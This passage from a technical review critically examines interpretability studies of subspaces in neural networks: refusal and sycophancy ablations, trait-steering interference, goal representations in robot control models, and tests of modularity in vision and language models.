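But even there, the private part was not specific to its category. Removing deception's private part in Llama changed the margin for deception by 0.29 and the margin for another category by as much as 0.41. For the whole subspace, the figures were 2.20 and 2.50. Removing the private part therefore had a much smaller effect, but it was no more selective. One reason may be that the split took out only what deception shares with sexual content. Llama's deception subspace also overlaps with those for harm (0.68) and breaches of policy (0.64), so the part that is private relative to sexual content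 may still be shared with these categories.

Adding dimensions made the ablations less selective. In Gemma, removing one direction per category changed that category's margin by 2.1 on average and the other categories' margins by 1.2. Removing three directions per category changed them by 4.2 and 5.1.

Overlap is also a poor guide to the size of a side effect. Across pairs of categories, layers and three models, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.24. Side effects may also differ depending on which subspace is removed, even though overlap is symmetric. In Gemma, removing the policy-breach subspace changed the margin for harm by 6.71, while removing the harm subspace changed the margin for policy breaches by 0.21. Effects were also uneven for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Removing the opinion subspace changed the margin for geography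 by 7.55, while removing the geography subspace changed the margin for opinion by 2.31.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each subspace aligns with the final decision. This explanation does not fit the refusal results in Gemma very well. The deception subspace is at least 75 degrees from the decision directions, yet removing it changed every margin by about 7 or more. The harm subspace comes within 57 degrees of them, but removing it changed no margin by more than 0.5.

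Whether refusal counts as shared may depend on the kind of refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, report that in Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests follow one direction across tasks, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests follow directions that vary by task and span more dimensions. At layer 17, the average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction, so a threshold of 0.5 would classify the two as not overlapping.

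### Why perpendicular steering directions still interfere

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. If the directions for two traits partly align, pushing along one also pushes along the other. An obvious remedy is to make them perpendicular.

Suppose a model encodes warmth as a = s + p and flattery as b = s + q, where s, p and q are perpendicular directions of length 1 and s is common to both traits. Subtracting from b its projection onto a gives

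b − ½a = ½s − ½p + q

This vector is perpendicular to a, but it still contains half of s. If later layers depend more on s than on p to produce warmth, steering towards flattery will still make the model warmer. The correction cancels the side effect only if those layers weight s and p equally.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the remedy on five personality traits. They steered each trait up and down, and a language model rated the replies from 1 to 5. With the original directions in Llama-3-8B, steering openness moved the openness rating by 3.1 points and the neuroticism rating by 3.5 in the opposite direction. After they made all five directions perpendicular, the ratings moved by 2.9 and 3.0 points. In Ministral-8B, the largest side effect of steering openness fell from 3.3 to 2.8 points. The replies also became less fluent. In *Activation-Space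 Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, making the directions strictly perpendicular substantially weakened the steering, perhaps because it pushed activations outside their normal range.

Shared directions may not explain all of this. A rater may see a curious, cheerful reply as both more open and less neurotic, and changing the geometry would not separate two traits that go together in the text. Later layers can also mix directions that start out perpendicular. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly the other appeared in the model's activations. It therefore proposes a stricter test, in which two directions are independent only if ablating either one does not change how strongly the other appears.

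A different correction works better, but still only partly. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation by how much of each steering vector it contains, as in the oblique removal of two non-orthogonal directions, and then sets those amounts to chosen values. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering away from sycophancy cut a warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector in the ordinary way raised the score only to 30, while the new method raised it to 43 with the same reduction in sycophancy.

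For strongly correlated traits, the method cut one trait's sensitivity to the steering of another from 1.51 to 0.83. But setting the amounts one after the other, without the skewed coordinates, gave 0.98 or 0.36, depending on which trait came first. The coordinates therefore seem to help mainly by removing the effect of order. Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that some interference remains.

### Finding what many layers have in common

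Principal angles compare directions within one space, so they can miss shared information that changes direction as it passes through a network. Suppose layer 40 stores an object's size along one direction and layer 60 stores it along a perpendicular one. Principal angles would show no overlap, although both layers order the objects the same way. Generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) looks for patterns across the items that the layers have in common, even if each layer stores them along different directions.

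Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, applied it to a reverse dictionary, in which a model sees a few descriptions with their words and must name the object in a new description. For "dried grape", the answer is "raisin". They used GCCA to find what layers 38 to 79 of Llama-3.1 70B have in common, and compared the results across sets of examples afterwards. The method has four steps:

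1. For each layer, make a table of activations with one row per object, in the same order every time, and subtract the average row.
2. Look for a common table G, with a few scores for each object, that every layer can reproduce as closely as possible through its own linear projection W_ℓ. In symbols, minimize the sum over layers of ‖G − X_ℓW_ℓ‖², where X_ℓ is the layer's table and the columns of G are perpendicular and of length 1.
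3. Solve this by building, for each layer, the matrix that turns any column of scores into the closest column the layer can reproduce. Add up these matrices and take the leading eigenvectors of the sum, which are the patterns that the layers reproduce best between them.
4. Shuffle the rows separately in each layer, so that they no longer match, and repeat 500 times. Keep the patterns whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

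The resulting subspace had 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192 at each layer. As the number of examples in the prompt rose from 1 to 24, subspaces from different sets of examples became more alike.

To test what the subspace does, Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt and patched in the subspace component from an intact run. Patching at around layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word when they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, and 88% when they corrupted the words in the examples. When they corrupted the description the model had to name, patching at around layer 42 recovered 98%.

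Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all of the model's performance except in the last layers. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct word by only a little over 1 even at the worst layers, which cuts the probability to about a third of its previous value. So the subspace is close to sufficient but not strictly necessary, and the model must have some other way to produce the answer.

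The strongest evidence comes from moving a concept between contexts. Xu and colleagues took the difference between two objects' activations under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace from another set, and added it to the activation for the second object. At around layer 44, this shifted the log-odds between the two words by 17 in favour of the first, nearly as much as a patch from the same context did. Random subspaces had far smaller effects. Since the rotation was computed from other objects, the result suggests that the model arranges concepts similarly under both sets of examples.

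The retention and ablation results are weaker evidence because the subspace is so large. The data come from at most 1,854 objects, so the centred activations span at most 1,853 dimensions, and the subspace has nearly two thirds that many. By the k/d rule, a random subspace of the same rank holds about 14% of a typical activation's squared length, so ablating it as a control probably removes much less of the activation than ablating the original subspace does.

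The size of the random control subspaces may also explain an apparent difference between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often did as well as the one from GCCA, and Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely less on an abstract subspace. But the GCCA subspace there has 1,537 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, or three quarters of them, so patching a random subspace of the same rank would probably restore most of the answer.

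Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for antonyms, capitals, landmarks and national parks, with a separate subspace for each task. They did not test whether the tasks share a subspace. GCCA could not be used to test this directly, because it needs matching rows in every table. Studies of dimensions shared between brains can get matching rows by showing everyone the same stimuli, but the countries in one list have no natural match among the adjectives in another.

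## Goals and movements in robot control models

A language model's task and its answer are both text, so it is hard to separate identifying the task from carrying it out. The two are easier to separate in a robot. If someone moves a bowl ten centimetres, a robot that has to fill it keeps the same goal but needs different movements. If a second bowl is then put in the old place, the original movements would fill the wrong bowl. Researchers can therefore vary the goal and the movements separately and check which one changes the activations in a subspace.

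### From images and an instruction to movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five of these models and looked most closely at Physical Intelligence's π0.5. In π0.5, PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, processes the images and the instruction. A second transformer, called the action expert, has 18 layers and d = 1,024 and produces the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a block of 50 actions. Each action is seven numbers: three that shift the gripper, three that rotate it, and one that opens or closes it.

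Most of the tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks. Its goal suite sets ten tasks in the same scene, so the model has to use the instruction to determine which task to do.

### Directions that tell four goals apart

To find out how goals appear in the expert's last layer, Grant and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA). PCA looks for directions of large variance, whatever causes it. LDA starts from labelled groups and looks for a direction w along which the groups' averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. It maximizes

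wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

where S_B measures how the group averages vary and S_W how the members of each group vary around their own average. With two groups and uncorrelated coordinates, the best w weights each coordinate by the difference between the averages divided by the variance within groups. Suppose the averages differ by 10 on the first coordinate, with a variance of 100, and by 2 on the second, with a variance of 0.25. The weights are then 0.1 and 8, so LDA relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. Like the least-squares probe for birth year, it can therefore pick out directions that have little effect on the model.

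Four groups allow at most three such directions. For four tasks from the goal suite, classifiers using the three directions identified the task with 71.9% accuracy on 114 samples, and were tested only on samples they had not been fitted to. Guessing would give about 25% if the tasks were equally common. Grant and colleagues then selected the 20 most important coordinates and described them as sufficient for identifying the goal. But the three directions can draw on all 1,024 coordinates, so their accuracy does not measure how well the 20 would do alone.

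It is also unclear whether the classifier detects goals. A robot moves differently when it opens a drawer than when it places a bowl, and the last layer of the part that generates movements should reflect this. A classifier could reach 71.9% by recognizing the movements.

Grant and colleagues point out that the top goal coordinates hardly overlap with the ones that most affect the gripper's motion, but we would expect this by chance. Sets of 20 goal coordinates and 15 action coordinates drawn at random from 1,024 would share 0.3 coordinates on average, and none about three-quarters of the time.

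### Transplanting 20 numbers

A better test is to change the goal coordinates while the robot works. For five pairs of tasks, Grant and colleagues recorded activations during one task, A, and inserted them at layer 17 while the model performed the other, B. Replacing all 1,024 coordinates reduced success at B from 100% to zero in four of the pairs. Replacing only the 20 goal coordinates left success at 100% in three pairs and at 67% in a fourth, where both tasks involve opening something.

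They take this as evidence that goal and movement are separable within the layer, because goal information from another task did not disrupt the movements. The result fits that account, but the robot would also carry on with B if nothing after layer 17 depended on the 20 coordinates. If those coordinates determined the goal, we would expect the robot to switch to task A and its success at B to collapse, which did not happen.

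A second transplant makes this explanation more plausible. Grant and colleagues report that replacing 15 coordinates associated with the gripper's motion "shows the same pattern". If those coordinates controlled the motion, inserting values from another task should have disrupted it. Neither set of coordinates had the effect expected from its label, and they do not report a transplant of randomly chosen coordinates for comparison.

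The transplant may have been too small to redirect the robot. If the activations for two tasks differ about equally in every coordinate, replacing 20 coordinates covers 2% of the squared distance between them, which makes the change 14% as large as replacing all 1,024. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues blended task A's whole activation into the last two layers in varying proportions, with 35 runs at each proportion. When they blended in a quarter of A, only 4 runs followed A's path and 19 still completed B. When they blended in half, 34 followed A's path. A 14% change might therefore fail whichever coordinates it used, although coordinates chosen because they distinguish the tasks probably cover more of the distance than average ones.

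A double dissociation would be evidence for separate goal and movement subspaces. Changing the goal component of the activations should make the robot perform a different task competently, and changing the movement component should alter how it performs the same task. Grant and colleagues write that their result "stops short of direct causal control over goal selection".

### Replaying a path and selecting a task

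Replacing the expert's whole activation does control the robot. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, inserting task A's activations during task B made the arm move more like A than B. To find out whether the inserted activations carried a goal or a path, Grant and colleagues replayed recorded activations on a physical arm after moving the target block 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper where the block had been during the recording. If another block was there, the arm picked it up; otherwise, the gripper closed on empty air. The activations carried a path to a location, regardless of which block was there.

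To study goals, Grant and colleagues intervened on the part of each model that processes language. They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, so nothing in the input specified the task. Then, at a single layer, they added the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler. Adding one direction at every word of the instruction was enough in π0.5, while SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T needed a different vector at each position. The table shows how often the robot completed the intended task.

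| Model | Filler only | Real instruction | Filler plus edit | Filler plus random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 92% | 52% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 96% | 56% | 3% |
| GR00T | 3% | 91% | 93% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 100% | 27% | 20% |

The edit worked in every model except OpenVLA-OFT, which runs images and text through a single transformer. An edit computed for a different task almost never led to the intended task (2 of 150 episodes in π0.5). π0.5's ten tasks share a scene and the filler carries no information about the task, so the added direction must select among them. This is much better evidence for a goal subspace than the transplant. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of PaliGemma, after a pilot had failed at layers 9 and 13, whereas the 20 coordinates come from the last layer of the expert. By that layer, the model may have already turned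 the choice of task into a movement.

The direction's meaning is less certain. It is the difference between the model's activations when it reads an instruction and when it reads filler, so it may encode the instruction's wording, much as function vectors encode a prompt's format. Paraphrasing the instruction would test this. Grant and colleagues also computed each edit in the scene where they used it, so the edit restores a task that the model could already perform there. They did not test the edit against a competing instruction.

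The direction may also encode a movement rather than a goal. In a separate benchmark with the objects moved, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%, even with normal instructions, so the model may largely be choosing among movements it learned in training. A direction that encoded "perform the third movement" would pass the steering test as easily as one that encoded "put the bowl on the stove". Computing the edit in one layout and applying it in another could distinguish them, but only in a model that can adapt to the new layout.

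### Subgoals inferred from unlabelled behaviour

A direction better deserves to be called a goal direction if it still works when the layout changes. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for such a direction in models trained to imitate other agents. Their first environment is a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. An agent has to visit certain colours in a given order. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair counts as a subgoal. A transformer learned to predict the agents' next moves and observations from recordings that contained no subgoal labels or rewards.

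A linear probe predicted the current subgoal from the activations with an accuracy that rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the middle layers, compared with 25% for random guessing. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent's first few steps often fit several destinations. As the agent kept moving, the probe assigned more probability to the correct destination.

To test whether such information can control behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues kept the transformer's weights fixed and trained a small linear controller for each subgoal. At one layer, it changes the activation h to

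h + Uh

where U is a matrix of low rank. Because the edit depends on h, it can differ with the agent's surroundings. Switching on the controllers in the right order solved a task of six subgoals in a new arrangement, when the training tasks had only three. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the probe could still read the subgoal close to the output.

Because the controllers learned from behaviour labelled by subgoal, their success shows only that a linear edit can set the destination. The transformer may use different directions when it sets its own destination.

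Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network to discover controllers without labels. They tested its output in a simulated four-legged robot whose predictor is a state-space model, a sequence model that does not use a transformer's attention. They collected the internal codes active when the robot reached a certain colour and inserted them 30 steps into runs in new layouts, when the robot was sometimes already heading elsewhere. Success at reaching the chosen colour rose from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for a pair of colours that never followed one another in training.

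These gains are modest, but the same code helped the robot reach the same colour when the route was different, whereas the activations replayed in π0.5's expert led the arm back to the old coordinates. The code therefore seems to specify a destination somewhat independently of the path. It could also override a course the robot was already on, which the steering tests on vision-language-action models did not cover.

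### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used grid worlds to test an open general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a grid written in text and asked it to move one step at a time to a cell marked G. They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations at the end of the prompt. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% to 76% of cells correctly. On average, it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position, even on the largest grids.

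A linear probe reached only 39% on grids of 11 by 11 cells, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. If so, methods that look for linear subspaces would miss it. The design of the probe is a simpler explanation. Its input is the activation h joined to the coordinates (x, y) of the cell in question, so its score for "goal" has the form

w·h + ax + by + c

The activation h adds the same amount to every cell's score, so the highest-scoring cell is in the same place whatever h contains. This probe therefore could not locate the goal across different grids, even if h encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. A linear probe that predicted the coordinates directly would be a fair test. When Arghal and colleagues predicted a single number, the distance to the goal, linear probes did about as well as nonlinear ones. Before the model reasoned, the linear probes explained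 42% of the variance and the nonlinear ones 40%.

A model can represent where the goal is without trying to get there. The prompt marks the goal with the letter G, and a model that was only describing the grid would also need to encode the letter's position. The subgoals in Kobayashi and colleagues' recordings are more informative about what the agent is trying to reach, because no symbol in the input marks which colour it is heading for.

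Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's move by patching in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Patching a single layer changed none of 456 moves. Patching every layer always changed the move, but doing this at the grid tokens amounts to giving the model the other grid.

They conclude that no single layer they tested holds the information that determines the action. The model may still use the activations they patched. Later tokens can copy the goal's position from the grid tokens in early layers, before a patch at layer 15 takes effect. If the patch is at the end of the prompt instead, the model can still get the position from the unchanged grid. The probes show that the goal's position is readable at these tokens, but we do not know whether the model uses it there.

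### Could goals have no fixed place in a network?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this kind of search can work at all. Their case against looking for goals inside a network has four premises:

1. A probe can detect a goal only if the goal leaves a recognizable trace inside the system.
2. Different systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal mechanisms, and even one system may have several.
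3. Part of what makes something a goal lies outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may only be looking for something yellow.
4. Classifiers fail to recover goals from networks in practice.

They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a chosen model of agency fits a system rather than an objective property of it.

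The fourth premise rests on an experiment in which Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then tested whether linear and nonlinear classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance.

It can be hard to identify a network's task from its weights, though. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. One task requires a product of 6, which the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both achieve. The other requires −6, which (2, −3) and (−2, 3) achieve. No straight line in the plane of a and b separates the two tasks, but feeding the number 1 into each network does distinguish them. Larger networks with hidden layers have far more ways to implement the same function. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers' limitations could explain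 the failure, but they attribute it to the many ways of realizing a goal. The example suggests that both explanations can be true, and that a network's weights may determine its task even when a classifier can't identify it from them.

Within one trained network, the weights are fixed, so every task uses the same coordinates, and later layers have to be able to read whatever earlier layers write. Two goals can therefore be compared within each network, even if different networks store the same goal along unrelated directions. The steering results for π0.5 show that something inside a network can mark its goal, at least if "goal" means which of ten known tasks the robot will perform. The task plane in small transformers is another example.

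Multiple realization still limits what we can conclude from such results. The edit that selects a task takes a different form in π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA, so finding a goal subspace in one model doesn't show where to look in another. Multiple realization can also occur within a single network, as Rajcic and Søgaard suggest and as the function vectors for the same relation in different formats illustrate. A subspace fitted to one way of presenting a goal may therefore fail to capture the same goal presented in other ways.

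A classifier on activations also cannot determine what a goal is about. During training, "pick up the red block" and "close the gripper at this location" may require the same behaviour, so either label would fit the same subspace equally well. When the block was moved, the behaviour of π0.5's expert matched the location description. Distinguishing other pairs of descriptions would require other changes to the environment, and the number of possible pairs is unlimited. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. For a goal subspace, those assumptions include which alternative goals the experiment could have distinguished.

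## Functions that separate by subspace but not by neuron

Swapping 20 individual coordinates between tasks did not make π0.5 switch goals, possibly because the model spreads a goal over so many coordinates that no small set determines it. Saha and colleagues built a method for cases like this. It tests whether two functions use separate neurons and, if they don't, whether a change of coordinates can still separate them.

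### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues call a network modular with respect to functions A and B if removing parts of its activations produces a double dissociation between them. To look for such parts, they multiply the activation h by a square matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first two blocks are meant for the two functions, and the third is the remainder. The levels differ in what Q can do:

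- At the unit level, Q only reorders the neurons, so every neuron belongs to exactly one block.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can be any rotation or reflection. The blocks are then perpendicular subspaces, and each can draw on every neuron.
- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. The subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.

Each level allows everything the stricter levels allow. The linear level adds skewed removal, which can remove one function without changing the other even when their directions are not orthogonal. Suppose a network uses the direction a = (1, 0) for function A and b = (0.6, 0.8) for function B, which are 53 degrees apart. If Q has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), it maps the activation 2a + 3b, or (3.8, 2.4), to (2, 3), the amounts of a and b. Setting the 2 to zero and applying the inverse of Q gives (1.8,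 2.4), which is 3b.

The condition number of Q is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least, which is 2 in this example. Separating two directions 10 degrees apart takes a condition number of about 11, and separating directions 1 degree apart takes about 115. Without a limit on the condition number, Q could separate any two directions that aren't identical.

### Two ways to train the matrix

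In networks with known tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with a linear readout for each block. One readout has to produce the correct outputs for task A from z_A alone, and the other those for task B from z_B. This makes each block sufficient for its task, but this part of the loss doesn't keep information about task B out of z_A.

For pretrained vision and language models, Q learns from minimal pairs, which are inputs that agree in one respect and differ in another. Take the sentence "The nurse helped the old man". "The old man got help from the nurse" has the same meaning but a different structure, while "The storm damaged the tall mast" has the same structure but a different meaning. In the meaning block, the original sentence should be close to its paraphrase. In the syntax block, it should be close to the sentence about the storm. The loss for each block is

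−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the sentence's similarity to its counterpart within the block, the sⱼ are its similarities to other sentences, and τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences between them. Because a sentence and its paraphrase differ in structure, any information about structure in the meaning block pushes them apart and raises the loss. This objective therefore discourages each block from holding the other's information.

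### Ablation in recurrent networks

All of the ablation results come from recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network carries a single hidden state forward and updates it at every time step. Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 units on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that have little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports the direction of the stronger of two stimuli.

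They score each decomposition with a double dissociation index:

index = max(smaller intended drop − larger side effect, 0)

In a second experiment, the networks received motion and colour together, and a cue indicated which to report. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

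For the two dissimilar tasks, the result depends on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. Softplus outputs almost zero for strongly negative inputs, so a unit can switch off during one task. Tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and has no such off state.

| Activation function | Unit level | Orthogonal level | Linear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
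| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In softplus networks, 74% of the units vary at least three times as much during one task as during the other, so even a split by neuron works well. In tanh networks, only 30% of the units do, and a split by neuron fails because its side effects are at least as large as its intended effects. A learned assignment of neurons to blocks raises the index only to 0.08, but a rotation separates the two tasks fairly well.

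The maximum index is 0.75 to 0.8, which would result from reducing each task to random responses without side effects. The intact networks score above 95%, and random responses would be right a fifth of the time because a response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target. The softplus networks come close to the maximum, while the best tanh result is about 60% of it.

In softplus networks, the linear level scores lower than the orthogonal level, even though every rotation is also an allowed linear map and the best linear map can't do worse than the best rotation. This can happen because the search minimizes the readouts' error instead of maximizing the index. Every 100 rounds of training, it saves the current matrix if the sum of the two intended drops has grown. Drops of 0.9 and 0.5 have a larger sum than two drops of 0.65 but a smaller minimum, so choosing them would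 lower the index even without side effects. The search for a linear map starts from the learned rotation and can replace it with a matrix that has a larger sum and a lower index. Saving matrices this way also means that selective damage influences which one the search returns, although Saha and colleagues measured the index itself on new trials.

In the motion and colour networks, which use tanh, only linear maps separate the functions. The index stays near zero for neurons and rotations at every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions, but reaches about 0.28 for linear maps with 15 dimensions per function. This is about three quarters of the maximum possible value of 0.37, which is the difference between the intact networks' 87% accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing.

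Regression is misleading about the same networks because it finds almost perpendicular directions for motion and colour, although the subspaces that the networks depend on are apparently not perpendicular. The single directions that best predict motion and colour have R² values of 0.77 and 0.76 and a cosine of −0.03, but removing either changes accuracy by less than half a point.

Removing the remainder lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both the motion and colour tasks, so it is task-general with respect to these two. Some loss is unsurprising, because the remainder makes up well over half of the 256 dimensions.

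### Content and style in vision models

Saha and colleagues redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings and trained Q on the resulting images to separate what an image shows from how it looks. Their test images combine 100 other photographs with 100 other styles, so each image shares its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

The style ratio is based on an image's 99 nearest neighbours within each subspace. It is the share of same-style neighbours in the style subspace divided by the share in the content subspace. The content ratio is defined the same way, and a ratio of 1 means no specialization. The results are for Swin-Base, a vision transformer.

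| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other architectures show the same pattern. The exception is the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, where the ratios stay below 1.3 even at the linear level.

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style dissociate "under subspace ablation", but in the vision and language models they only looked up nearest neighbours. That method shows only that the subspaces contain different information, so neither qualifies as task-specific. The missing experiment, which they name themselves, is to project out the content subspace and check whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements do not.

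Retrieval also makes the linear level look better for a reason unrelated to angles. Nearest neighbours depend on distances, and a linear map can stretch the useful directions within a subspace and shrink the others, while a rotation preserves all lengths. Some of the rise from 7.2 to 16.1 may therefore come from rescaling, so it is weak evidence that the two subspaces aren't orthogonal. Ablation avoids this problem because stretching directions within a subspace doesn't change what is deleted when the subspace is removed.

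### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues trained the language decompositions on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same structure. They tested the decompositions on 627 other sentences from a brain-imaging study and also tried to predict the study's recordings from the subspaces. For each test sentence, the task was to pick out one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same structure, or one sentence with the same structure among 70 paraphrases.

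The score compares the two subspaces. If the syntax subspace finds the structural match 80% of the time and the meaning subspace finds it 20% of the time, the syntax score is (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, syntax and meaning scored 0.33 and 0.16 at the unit level, 0.85 and 0.67 at the orthogonal level, and 0.94 and 0.66 at the linear level. The paper's running text gives these as GPT-2 XL's scores, but the table's caption lists them under Pythia 410M, and the full results in the appendix confirm the caption. GPT-2 XL scored zero for both syntax and meaning at the unit level, and 0.95 and 0.79 at the linear level.

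The two subspaces probably do not hold syntax and meaning in any deep sense. Paraphrases often reuse content words such as "library" and "books". Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the syntax result more striking, because sentences with the same structure rarely have the same token at the same position. But nearly all their examples of such sentences contain "through", "their" and "when". Counting matches by position misses these shared words whenever a longer word earlier in one sentence shifts the later tokens. A subspace for function words and another for content words could produce much of the result.

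### Does a flexible map find structure or create it?

The more freedom Q has, the more we should worry that the training created the separation. Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

- They trained linear maps on pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as picking the stronger stimulus with and without a delay. The highest index for any such pair was 0.05, across all subspace sizes and condition-number limits.
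- In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretch space by the same amounts scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.01.
- In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios down to about 1.
- On images of handwritten digits, the method separated content from style but could not separate content from the category of digit, which the content determines.

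Random maps are a weak baseline because a few random directions rarely contain much that a network needs. Shuffled targets are also weak because they leave the map with nothing to learn. The overlapping tasks are more convincing because training used correct targets for both tasks and still produced no dissociation. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for dissimilar tasks are the best across all settings, so the comparison is fair, though a typical setting may score lower.

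The ablations use the network's original weights, so Q cannot create a dissociation that the network doesn't have. But passing at the linear level requires less than the word "modular" suggests. Suppose a network's later steps use one weighted sum of the activation for function A and another for function B. A map with these two sums as coordinates can change one and hold the other fixed, whatever the angle between them, as long as the condition number stays within its limit. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any two different sums would pass. A dissociation at this level therefore shows that the network doesn't depend on the same sums for both functions, but not whether it computes the functions separately.

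A lower limit on the condition number makes the test stricter. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, enough in the two-dimensional example to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. Most solutions were far below 10,000, and the separation also appeared at much lower condition numbers.

### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Neurons can still be informative in large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialized neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover four domains, each supported by a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

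Every task consists of pairs of problems with a small change that reverses the answer. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, while "The key on the table" calls for "is". For each neuron in the hidden layer of each MLP, Han and colleagues calculate

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 0.8 for "keys" and 0.2 for "key", and the gradient is 0.5, its attribution is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and also influences the output.

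Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, largely recovered the four domains.

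The separation is partial. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so tasks from different domains share around 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. Two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of each set. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap within domains is just 1.4 times the overlap between them.

Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons matter. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a second task, set those neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative problem. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on the second task.

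| Domain of the neurons | Number of tasks | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The overall averages are 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 between them. About two thirds of the within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, and weighting the four domains equally lowers the within-domain average to 19.1. The difference for social reasoning is not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

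The inserted values come from a problem with the opposite answer, so they push the model towards a mistake rather than just removing information. Inserting average values instead did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, the fall shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 points within physical reasoning. Tasks in other domains lost only about 0.6 points, so the effect was still selective, but it was small outside formal reasoning and language.

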